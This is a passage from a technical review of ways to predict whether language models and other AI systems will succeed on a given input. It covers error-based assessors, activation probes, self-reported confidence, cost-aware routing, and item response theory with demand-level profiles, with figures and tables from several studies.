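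Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 tabular data sets, on subjects ranging from house prices to credit card fraud. Ten involved predicting a number, and ten involved choosing between classes. For each data set, they trained subject models based on decision trees in up to 255 configurations and recorded every model's error on every test instance. They then trained assessors on different measures of these errors and checked how well the predicted errors ranked the instances.

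Assessors trained on signed errors were worse at predicting the size of an error than assessors trained directly on its size, even though a signed error also shows whether the forecast was too high or too low. On nine of the ten numerical data sets, an assessor using a popular tree-based method did worse when trained on signed squared errors than when trained directly, and on the other data set the two tied.

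This is probably because predictions drift towards the average. If a program overestimates half of a group of similar households by ten units and underestimates the other half by ten, the average signed error is zero. An assessor that learns this average will predict no error for any household, although every forecast is off by ten.

The best measure to train on was a logistic error. If *e* is the error and *ē* is the average size of the subject model's errors, it is

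$$L(e) = \frac{2}{1 + 3^{-|e|/\bar{e}}} - 1.$$

The logistic error gives an error of average size a score of 0.5 and one three times as large a score of 0.93, and it never exceeds 1. Squaring makes the larger error count nine times as much as the smaller one. When the aim was to predict squared errors, training on the logistic error beat training directly on squared errors on most of the ten data sets, with eight more wins than losses. When the aim was to predict absolute errors, it had three more wins than losses.

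Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that squared errors give too much weight to a few extreme cases. In a data set on software projects, some projects had a true cost near 14,000 while the models predicted between 4,000 and 10,000. Errors this large are often due to chance or to facts missing from the data, so an assessor cannot learn to predict them, but they can still dominate what it learns if it trains on squared errors. The researchers who predicted the running times of auction solvers took logarithms for much the same reason.

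For the classification tasks, the outcome was a score based on the probability the subject model gave to the correct class. The best measure to train on was the logarithm of that probability, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithmic score drops from −2.3 to −4.6, while the quadratic score, a close relative of the Brier score, drops only from −0.62 to −0.96. Assessors trained on the logarithmic score predicted the quadratic score better on eight of the ten data sets. Neither harsh nor mild penalties were better across both sets of experiments, because the best choice depends on how the subject model's errors are distributed.

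Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the predictions, so their comparison is of limited use to anyone who needs more than a ranking. Converting a logistic error to a squared error keeps the instances in the same order, but it can make every prediction too low. For example, if a forecast is equally likely to be off by zero or by ten, its average error is five. Squaring that gives 25, but the average squared error is 50. A company that only wants the safest tenth of its households can ignore this problem, but one with a fixed limit on squared error should check the converted predictions against real outcomes.

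None of the 20 data sets involved a language model. The choice does not arise for answers scored as right or wrong, because converting two values gives two values again. It would arise for outcomes such as toxicity, cost or the share of repeated attempts that succeed. For measures with several components, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest predicting each component separately and combining the predictions, but they did not test this.

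### What different inputs can capture

The designer of an assessor for language models also has to turn each prompt into numbers. Surface features such as those in the data-wrangling study take the least computation, since simple text-matching rules can extract them. They are also easy to interpret, because a researcher can test their importance by leaving some out, as in the auction study. But somebody has to choose them for each kind of task. For example, an @ sign may help predict success at reformatting email addresses but is of little use for questions about medicine.

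Word counts can be computed for any text. *100 instances is all you need* tried the frequency of each word in the prompt, and averages of word embeddings from two older programs, Word2vec and FastText. With embeddings, an assessor can apply what it learned about "physician" to a prompt that mentions a doctor. However, averaging them discards word order, so "Is A heavier than B?" and "Is B heavier than A?" get the same average, as do many longer questions that differ only in how their parts are arranged.

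A modern embedding model reads the whole prompt and converts it into a list of numbers that can depend on word order. *100 instances* used an OpenAI model that returns 3,072 numbers. On questions like those in the training data, assessors with these embeddings did best more often than those with the simpler features, and the first 1,024 numbers were enough. This method requires one call to the embedding model per prompt. If another company runs that model, the user has to send the prompt to that company, which a hospital may be unwilling to do.

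Embedding models are built to represent a question's meaning rather than its difficulty. "What is 12 × 11?" and "What is 7,346 × 2,918?" are both multiplication questions and would probably have similar embeddings, but a language model is far more likely to get the first one right. An assessor that relies on embeddings may therefore learn mostly which topics the language model does badly on. This would fit the finding in *100 instances* that its assessors became much weaker on kinds of question absent from their training data, although the paper also raises the possibility that the models' failures on those questions are inherently hard to predict.

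Fine-tuning a small language model avoids having to choose the features in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to predict success directly from the text of the question. In principle such a model can learn that long multiplications are harder than short ones, or that a double negative causes trouble, without anyone having thought of either. It needs many records, and a shortage of them may explain BERT's poor results at predicting difficulty, mentioned earlier. It is also harder to find out what its predictions depend on. *General Scales* compares the fine-tuned model with a forest that uses ratings of each question's mental demands, an approach with its own section below.

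If the purpose is to save computing, the assessor's size also matters. An assessor with eight billion parameters is larger than three of the four GPT-3 models that Zhou and colleagues studied, so using it to screen questions for those three would make little sense. It makes more sense when the subject model is many times larger or writes thousands of words before it answers, because the assessor only has to read the question and produce a single number.

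All these inputs describe the question, and none depends on what happens inside the subject model as it processes the question. For the small mathematics model in the first section, a probe on the model's activations did much better than predictors based on a question's length or words. That comparison did not include embeddings or fine-tuned language models, which are stronger, so it does not show how much of the gap a better external assessor could close.

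## The case for asking the model itself

An embedding of a question about a rare drug is the same whichever model answers it. But one model may have seen the drug hundreds of times in training and another never, so their chances of answering correctly can differ greatly. A separate predictor can learn about this difference only indirectly, from each model's results on similar questions, which are weak evidence about one obscure fact. The main reason to look for a forecast inside the model is that its computation should differ depending on whether it has learned the fact.

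Developers can train a model to forecast whether it will succeed on an input, or read a forecast from its activations with a probe. Both methods need access to the model's weights, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses a model on another company's servers. Anyone can ask a model for a forecast in words, but so far these forecasts have been much less accurate.

### Training a model to estimate whether it knows

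In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models at Anthropic to estimate, from a question alone, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They also studied P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, which a model can estimate only once there is an answer to judge.

To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". They added a value head to the model, which is a small extra output that converts the activations at the last token of the question into a probability. They then fine-tuned the whole model, along with the head, to predict the labels. If the model answers a question correctly a share *s* of the time, the average penalty for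 an estimate *p* is

$$-s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when *p* = *s*. The head therefore learns to estimate a success rate, even though every label is a yes or a no.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without having the knowledge the question is meant to test. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picked numbers at random, it would be right about three quarters of the time without knowing what "composite" means.

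The table shows results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. One version learned P(IK) only from trivia questions, and the other from the first four tasks in the table. Neither trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
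| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The estimates were well calibrated on trivia but often badly calibrated on new tasks, where they were mostly too low. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had trained on arithmetic. On passages, it gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. More varied training data helped, but on school mathematics the estimates went from too low to too high. P(IK)'s probabilities therefore can't be taken at face value on a new kind of question, even when the ranking is good.

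P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the model had learned P(IK) only from questions without added context. For mathematics problems, P(IK) rose as they revealed more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it. An outsider who read the whole prompt could also notice the article or the hint, so these results aren't evidence of private information. They do show that P(IK) reflects more than which topics the model tends to fail on. It may still partly measure how hard a question is for any model, and only direct comparisons with outsiders can settle that.

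### How much the model has to change

Because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, P(IK) may partly reflect that training. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares predictors that leave the model unchanged with predictors that adjust it. These predictors read a proposed answer as well as the question, so they verify answers rather than forecast success, but the comparison still helps show how to extract what a model has learned.

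The first methods tested needed no training. On multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gives to its chosen option is a useful guide to whether that option is correct, because each option is a single token. In free text, a model divides its probability among all the ways of phrasing the same answer, so a correct answer can have a low probability. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave poorly calibrated estimates, and calibration didn't improve with more capable models.

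They then trained predictors on about 20,000 graded answers. A small network that read the unchanged model's activations beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions. To do well on open-ended questions, they had to adjust the model itself with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. The estimates weren't specific to the model that made them, which weakens the idea that they reflect private knowledge.

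### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives a weight to each of the several thousand numbers in *h*, the subject model's activations at one layer and one token, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In the version that Lugoloobi and colleagues used for right-or-wrong outcomes, the estimated probability of success is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}},$$

where *w* is the list of weights. This is logistic regression with activations as the inputs.

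The researcher has to choose where in the text to read the activations. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can only reflect that token and the ones before it. The probe therefore has to read them near the end of the prompt. In a chat model, the question is followed by a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the reply. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each of these positions and every layer.

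The labels come from grading the model's answers, for example by whether the most frequent of five is correct. A probe has thousands of weights and sometimes only a few hundred training questions, so it can easily fit accidents of the training data. To limit this, Lugoloobi and colleagues penalised large weights. They used a fifth of the training questions to choose the layer, the position and the strength of the penalty. They also used those questions for Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the probe's scores into calibrated probabilities. They then scored the chosen probe on the test questions.

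Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe. They averaged the activations for questions the model had answered correctly, averaged those for questions it had answered incorrectly, and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}.$$

A question's score is how far the model's activations for it lie along this direction. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. About 160 questions were enough for a useful probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Probes on early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model.

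### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes only on trivia questions, then tested them on several other kinds. They compared the probes with an assessor that used embeddings of the questions and was also trained only on trivia, and with the confidence the models stated when asked. The table shows the AUROC for each method, averaged over six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

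| Test questions | Probe | Assessor with embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better on the other factual questions, except on Olympic medals, where the assessor was ahead for one model. We would expect this pattern if the assessor had learned which trivia topics a model is bad at, while the probe had found something closer to whether the model has the fact. This is good evidence that the model contains information about whether it will answer correctly, although the assessor was simple and had not been trained on questions about cities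 or sums.

In mathematics, the probe ranked simple sums well for every model, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86, but was close to chance on word problems that take several steps. Probes trained on the word problems did reasonably well, so the activations did contain relevant information, but along a different direction from the one that worked for trivia.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. It also got some high-scoring questions wrong, such as A. A. Milne's birth year, which it gave as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe therefore seems to measure something like confidence, which can be misplaced.

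### Human difficulty and the model's own success

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues asked whether a model's activations reflect how hard a problem is for people or how likely the model is to solve it. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, with difficulty ratings based on students' results.

Separate probes were trained to predict the students' difficulty ratings and the model's own success rate. The table shows the rank correlation between predictions and true values for two mathematics models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons. The word-based predictor uses only how often each word appears in the problem, giving rare words more weight.

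| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Own success, probe | Own success, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Oddly, a model's activations predict students' performance better than the model's own. Part of the reason is probably that the students' ratings come from a large amount of data, while GPT-OSS answered each problem only five times, so its measured success rate could take only six values. But at every reasoning setting, the probe for the model's own success predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the students' actual ratings did, so it wasn't just a worse measure of human difficulty.

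Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested probes on three other sets of mathematics problems and on programming tasks, using more Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On programming, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but the word-based predictor reached 0.86. For the DeepSeek model, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 to 0.81. Much of the models' success on programming tasks was therefore predictable from the text alone.

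### What happens when the model reasons for longer

When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's average AUROC over three sets of mathematics problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe, which uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, reached 0.76 at high reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict with a linear probe, but that some of the information remains in another form.

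The results for each set give a different picture.

| Test set | Linear, low reasoning | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Non-linear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.782 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.764 |

Most of the fall comes from AIME, a 30-problem competition. At high reasoning, GPT-OSS solved 28 of the problems, so the figures of 0.375 and 0.858 depend on where the probes ranked the other two. Without AIME, the linear probe's average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and the non-linear probe is worse than the linear one on both remaining sets. The recovery to 0.76 is therefore weak evidence that the information survives in another form.

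The evidence for a smaller decline is better. On the AMC problems (2,975 in the test set), the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.735 and then to 0.691. Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH, probes reached 0.85 for the mathematics version and 0.84 for the general chat version, but only 0.74 for the version trained to reason at length.

Longer reasoning could have this effect because more happens after the probe takes its measurement. A model that answers immediately has done much of the relevant computation by the end of the prompt. A model that writes thousands of words first may try a bad approach or make a mistake partway through, and may or may not catch the error. Whether it catches the error can vary between attempts at the same problem, but a probe that reads only the prompt must give every attempt the same score.

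Kirin found direct evidence that some of the information useful for predicting success appears only once a model starts reasoning. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same logic question, a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A probe on the prompt would have done no better than chance, because both answers in a pair share the same prompt. A separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the first probe, which means much of the new information was visible in the text.

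Longer reasoning also changes which problems a model fails. If it mostly helps with problems that were too hard for a quick answer, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from careless slips, ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key, which have little to do with how hard a problem looks.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because the activations continue to track how hard a problem is for humans, while the model's success depends on this less and less. GPT-OSS writes more on problems that students find hard, even when it can solve them reliably, and this tendency grows with the reasoning setting. The explanation fits the results on AMC problems, where predictions of human difficulty stayed accurate throughout. It would also explain why the word-based predictor got worse at higher settings. That predictor's decline shows that at least part of the outcome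 had become harder to predict from the problem itself. It can't be due to information moving to a part of the activations that a linear probe cannot read, because the predictor doesn't use activations.

### Using probes to choose a model

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes in a router, a program that chooses which model should handle each problem. It could choose among Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DeepSeek model and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Each had its own probe, and the router picked the option *i* with the highest value of

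$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i,$$

where the first term is the probe's estimated probability of success on problem *x*, the second is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap option has a 90% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.2, the values are 0.88 and 0.75, so the router picks the cheap option. With λ at 0, it ignores cost and picks the expensive one.

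The table shows results on MATH, at one provider's prices. The perfect router knows in advance which options will succeed.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

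The claim that routing cuts costs by up to 70% compares the router's $12.56 with the $40 for high reasoning. Always using medium reasoning would save slightly more, with accuracy 0.6 percentage points lower than high reasoning. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium reasoning and costs 78 cents more. Its result with λ at 0 is more impressive, because it was more accurate than any single option and still cost about a third less than high reasoning.

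On AIME, the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high reasoning at about two thirds of the cost, but the test again had only 30 problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, routing offered almost no benefit because Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was about as accurate as any other option and among the cheapest. In all three cases, the favourable figures come from trying many values of λ, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

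### Asking for a forecast in words

If a model states its own chance of success in words, predicting the outcome requires neither a probe nor access to the weights. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten. They hoped that worked examples in the prompt would help it with new kinds of question, but they saw no large gains in early experiments and went back to the value head. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was usually far less informative than their activations. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on simple sums, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

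Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect models to forecast their own success poorly. Language models learn from human writing, and most people judge their own chances badly on unfamiliar tasks. A model that imitates their writing would be just as badly calibrated unless further training corrected it.

In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how another language model, the judge, would grade their answers. They wanted a small model on a phone or laptop to answer when it expected a good grade and otherwise pass the question to a larger model. The judge graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad", and each tested model had to predict its grade in one word before answering. They tested 11 models, with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters, on medicine, factual topics, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university exam questions.

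Without further help, the larger models did fairly well, especially the ones that reason before answering. The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes did worse.

Ashley and colleagues then added a report card to the prompt. It listed the model's most common grade on each set of questions, with separate grades for subjects such as law and chemistry. The share of correct predictions rose by 55 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and by 37 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Changes for the other nine models ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 15. The researchers describe an average improvement of up to 55%, but only Llama 3.2 1B improved that much.

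The gains for Llama 3.2 1B were largest in competition mathematics and scientific programming, at about 90 points each. Its usual grade on the report card was "bad" in both. Always predicting "bad" is accurate for a model that nearly always fails, but a constant forecast can't identify the successes. An outsider with the same report card could make the same forecast, so the improvement comes more from the recorded test results than from anything inside the model.

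Fine-tuning four small models on their past grades had similarly uneven results. The share of correct predictions rose by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B, 24 for Llama 3.2 3B and 7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2 for MobileLLM 0.9B. Ashley and colleagues note that their fine-tuned predictors did best for small models, whose grades were less varied. They didn't test a complete system that passes questions to a larger model. Such a system would depend less on the overall accuracy of the predictions than on how well they identified the few questions a small model could handle.

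## The case for comparing abilities with demands

To work out a child's dose of a drug, a language model has to recall the usual dose per kilogram and multiply it by the child's weight. A model with good medical knowledge and poor arithmetic will often get this wrong, and anyone who knew both facts about the model could predict and explain the failure. Embedding-based assessors and activation probes give a probability without a reason, because few of the thousands of numbers they use mean anything to a person.

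Some researchers therefore want to predict success by comparing how much of each ability an instance requires with how much the system has. They also expect such predictions to carry over better to new tasks. For example, questions about tax and drug doses share few words, but if both need the same arithmetic, results on one should help predict results on the other.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

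The approach comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed to analyse exams. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, a system has an ability θ, an instance has a difficulty β, and the probability of success is

$$P = \sigma(\theta - \beta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose the nurse's model has an ability of 1.5. Its chance of success is σ(1), or 73%, on a question with a difficulty of 0.5. The chance falls to 50% at a difficulty of 1.5 and to 18% at a difficulty of 3. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

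Nobody can observe θ or β directly, so researchers take a table of which systems got which instances right and find the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. The predicted chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, and the zero point is a convention.

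The two-parameter model adds a slope *a* for each instance:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - \beta)\big).$$

Psychometricians call *a* the instance's discrimination, which is different from an assessor's discrimination. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance of success is 88% if *a* is 2 and 62% if *a* is 0.5. A low value means strong systems do only slightly better than weak ones on that instance, perhaps because the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. A three-parameter model also includes a minimum probability of success, since anyone can guess the right answer to a four-option question about a quarter of the time.

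The one-parameter model is a very restricted assessor that gives each system one number and each instance another, and predicts success from the difference. The four million records behind *EmbedLLM* would need only 36,166 parameters, one for each model and each question. But the model has to rank all questions in the same order of difficulty for every system. Giving each question its own slope relaxes this, because a question with a steep slope can be the easier of two for a strong system and the harder for a weak one. Still, as long as the slopes are positive, neither version can represent reversals like those among the SAT solvers.

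### Questions that no system has attempted

IRT can fill gaps in a table of results. If fifty models have answered a question, their results give an estimate of its difficulty, β, which can be used to predict how a fifty-first model will do once its ability is known from other questions. The nurse's question is new, so there are no results from which to estimate β. The best guess is the average difficulty, so any single model would have the same predicted chance of success on every new question, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

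The solution is to predict β from features of the question. Psychometricians have done this since at least 1973 with the linear logistic test model, which treats difficulty as a weighted sum of demands:

$$\beta_j = \sum_k w_k d_{jk}.$$

Here *d* is how much question *j* requires of demand *k*, and the weights *w* come from past results. If arithmetic has a weight of 0.8 and recall a weight of 0.5, a question that needs two units of arithmetic and one of recall has a difficulty of 2.1. A model with an ability of 1.5 would have a 35% chance of answering it correctly. The formula still gives each model a single ability, so it can explain why a question is hard but not why a particular model will fail on it.

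Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained regressions to predict IRT difficulties from the features of an instance. In 2025, Truong and colleagues predicted these difficulties from an embedding of the question.

### Predicting which coding tasks an agent will solve

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) applied this method to coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, costs $350 to $500 on average, which is a good reason to predict the results instead.

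They gave the model and the scaffold separate abilities and added them:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta_{\text{task}}).$$

A model with an ability of 1.2 in a scaffold that adds 0.3 has a 62% chance of succeeding on a task with a difficulty of 1. Different benchmarks seldom test the same agents, but they often share models or scaffolds, so rating models and scaffolds separately makes it possible to combine the benchmarks' results.

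To predict the difficulty of new tasks, Ge and colleagues first fitted ordinary IRT to past results, then used ridge regression to predict the fitted difficulties from features of each task. Some features were embeddings, and others were ratings from a language-model judge, such as how much specialist knowledge the task required. The judge could read the problem statement, the state of the code repository, the tests that decided whether the agent succeeded, and the reference solution.

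The table shows the AUROC on held-out tasks from four benchmarks. The baseline uses each agent's average success rate on the training tasks as its prediction. The upper limit comes from an IRT model fitted to all the results, including the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Ratings, problem statement only | Ratings, all sources | Ratings and embeddings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
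| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The baseline scores well above 0.5 because the comparison pools agents of different strength, so a method can get a respectable AUROC even when its difficulty estimates are poor. The gain from features is still substantial on SWE-bench Verified. The extra sources helped much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. On GSO, where the agent must make a program run faster, ratings of the problem statement alone did slightly worse than the baseline, and the reference solution was the most useful addition.

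Tests and solutions probably help because a bug with a short report can need a large repair, and because tests often check code that the report never mentions. Only the designer of a benchmark has them, so the 0.841 figure applies to estimating how hard a draft benchmark will be. For a programmer who wants to know whether an agent will fix a bug, 0.786 is a better guide.

Ge and colleagues also predicted results for new pairings of a model and a scaffold, on tasks that other agents had already attempted. The AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the upper limit, but the training data had to include both the model and the scaffold in other pairings. They caution that simple addition may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds. Predictions for a new benchmark were much weaker, with a best AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline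 0.637).

### Eighteen scales instead of one

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026) replaces the single difficulty with 18 demand levels. Eleven concern abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five concern branches of knowledge. The remaining two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the instance is to have appeared in public sources, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need. Volume matters because ten simple additions require no more mathematical skill than one but give ten chances to make a mistake.

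Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three example questions per level. A classic test of whether somebody understands another person's false belief might be at level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels should mean the same thing on every scale. In principle, a question is at level *l* if a sample of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would have a 95% chance of including somebody who could answer it, so level 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail, which is 75 for a question with four options.

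OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. It rated one question about a 58-year-old man at level 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), level 4 for natural sciences, level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 0 for modelling minds.

#### From test results to an ability profile

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the instances. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only the instances in which no other demand was higher than the demand on that scale. The question about the 58-year-old man therefore counts towards the model's knowledge of applied sciences and not towards its arithmetic. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling logistic curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

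For example, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it got 62% right. If a test designer added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

A model's 18 abilities make up its profile. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. One can use a profile to explain a failure as well as predict it. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail on an instance with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is only 2 and the instance demands 4.

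IRT estimates abilities from a whole group of systems' results, so adding new systems can change every system's estimates. Here, each model's profile depends only on its own results. Other researchers have looked for a few underlying factors that explain scores across many benchmarks. In the *ADELE technical blog*, members of the team object that it is inconsistent to claim that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities while describing their abilities as jagged.

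### Results on familiar and unfamiliar instances

To predict success, the researchers trained a random forest for each subject model, using the 19 demand levels of each instance as input. They compared it with a random forest trained on averaged word embeddings and with LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the text of the questions. Training took four seconds with the demand levels, 160 seconds with the embeddings and 300 hours on one graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The four seconds don't include the time needed to rate the questions.

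They measured calibration by expected calibration error, which groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the gap between the predicted and observed success rates. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Test instances | Measure | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
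| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| From new tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked instances as well as the fine-tuned model did and gave more accurate probabilities. They ranked instances better than the fine-tuned model on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks, as one would expect if they describe what makes questions hard in general. A predictor that uses the text can learn which benchmark a question resembles, which helps little on a benchmark it has never seen.

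The embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.389 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. This may be partly an artefact of the test. When researchers leave an easy benchmark out of the training data, the average success rate in the remaining data falls, so a predictor that relies mostly on that average will give low estimates for the easy questions. Pooling the predictions for all the held-out benchmarks can then rank easy questions below hard ones.

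The averages also hide a difference between GPT-4o and two reasoning models. On new benchmarks, predictions of GPT-4o's success had an AUROC of 0.826 with demand levels and 0.740 with the fine-tuned LLaMA. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, the figures were 0.710 and 0.704. For the largest DeepSeek reasoning model in the study, they were 0.703 and 0.696. The advantage of demand levels for these two models on new benchmarks was almost entirely in calibration.

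#### The claim of 90% accuracy

The paper's main results are AUROCs and calibration errors. The highest AUROC among them is 0.882, for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. Press accounts have said that the method predicts success with around 90% accuracy, but an AUROC measures ranking, so 0.882 doesn't mean that 88% of the forest's predictions are right.

The calibration plots in the paper's supplement show how many predictions fell into each tenth of the probability range, so they can be used to estimate the share of right predictions. If an estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, about 83% of the predictions for GPT-4o would be right, compared with 71% from always predicting success. For o1, the figures would be about 86% and 84%. For Babbage-002, an old and weak OpenAI model, the forest appears never to have given an estimate above 50%. It would therefore predict failure every time,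 which would be right on 90% of the instances but miss every success. These figures are for familiar tasks, and success on new benchmarks is harder to predict.

### Predicting by subtraction alone

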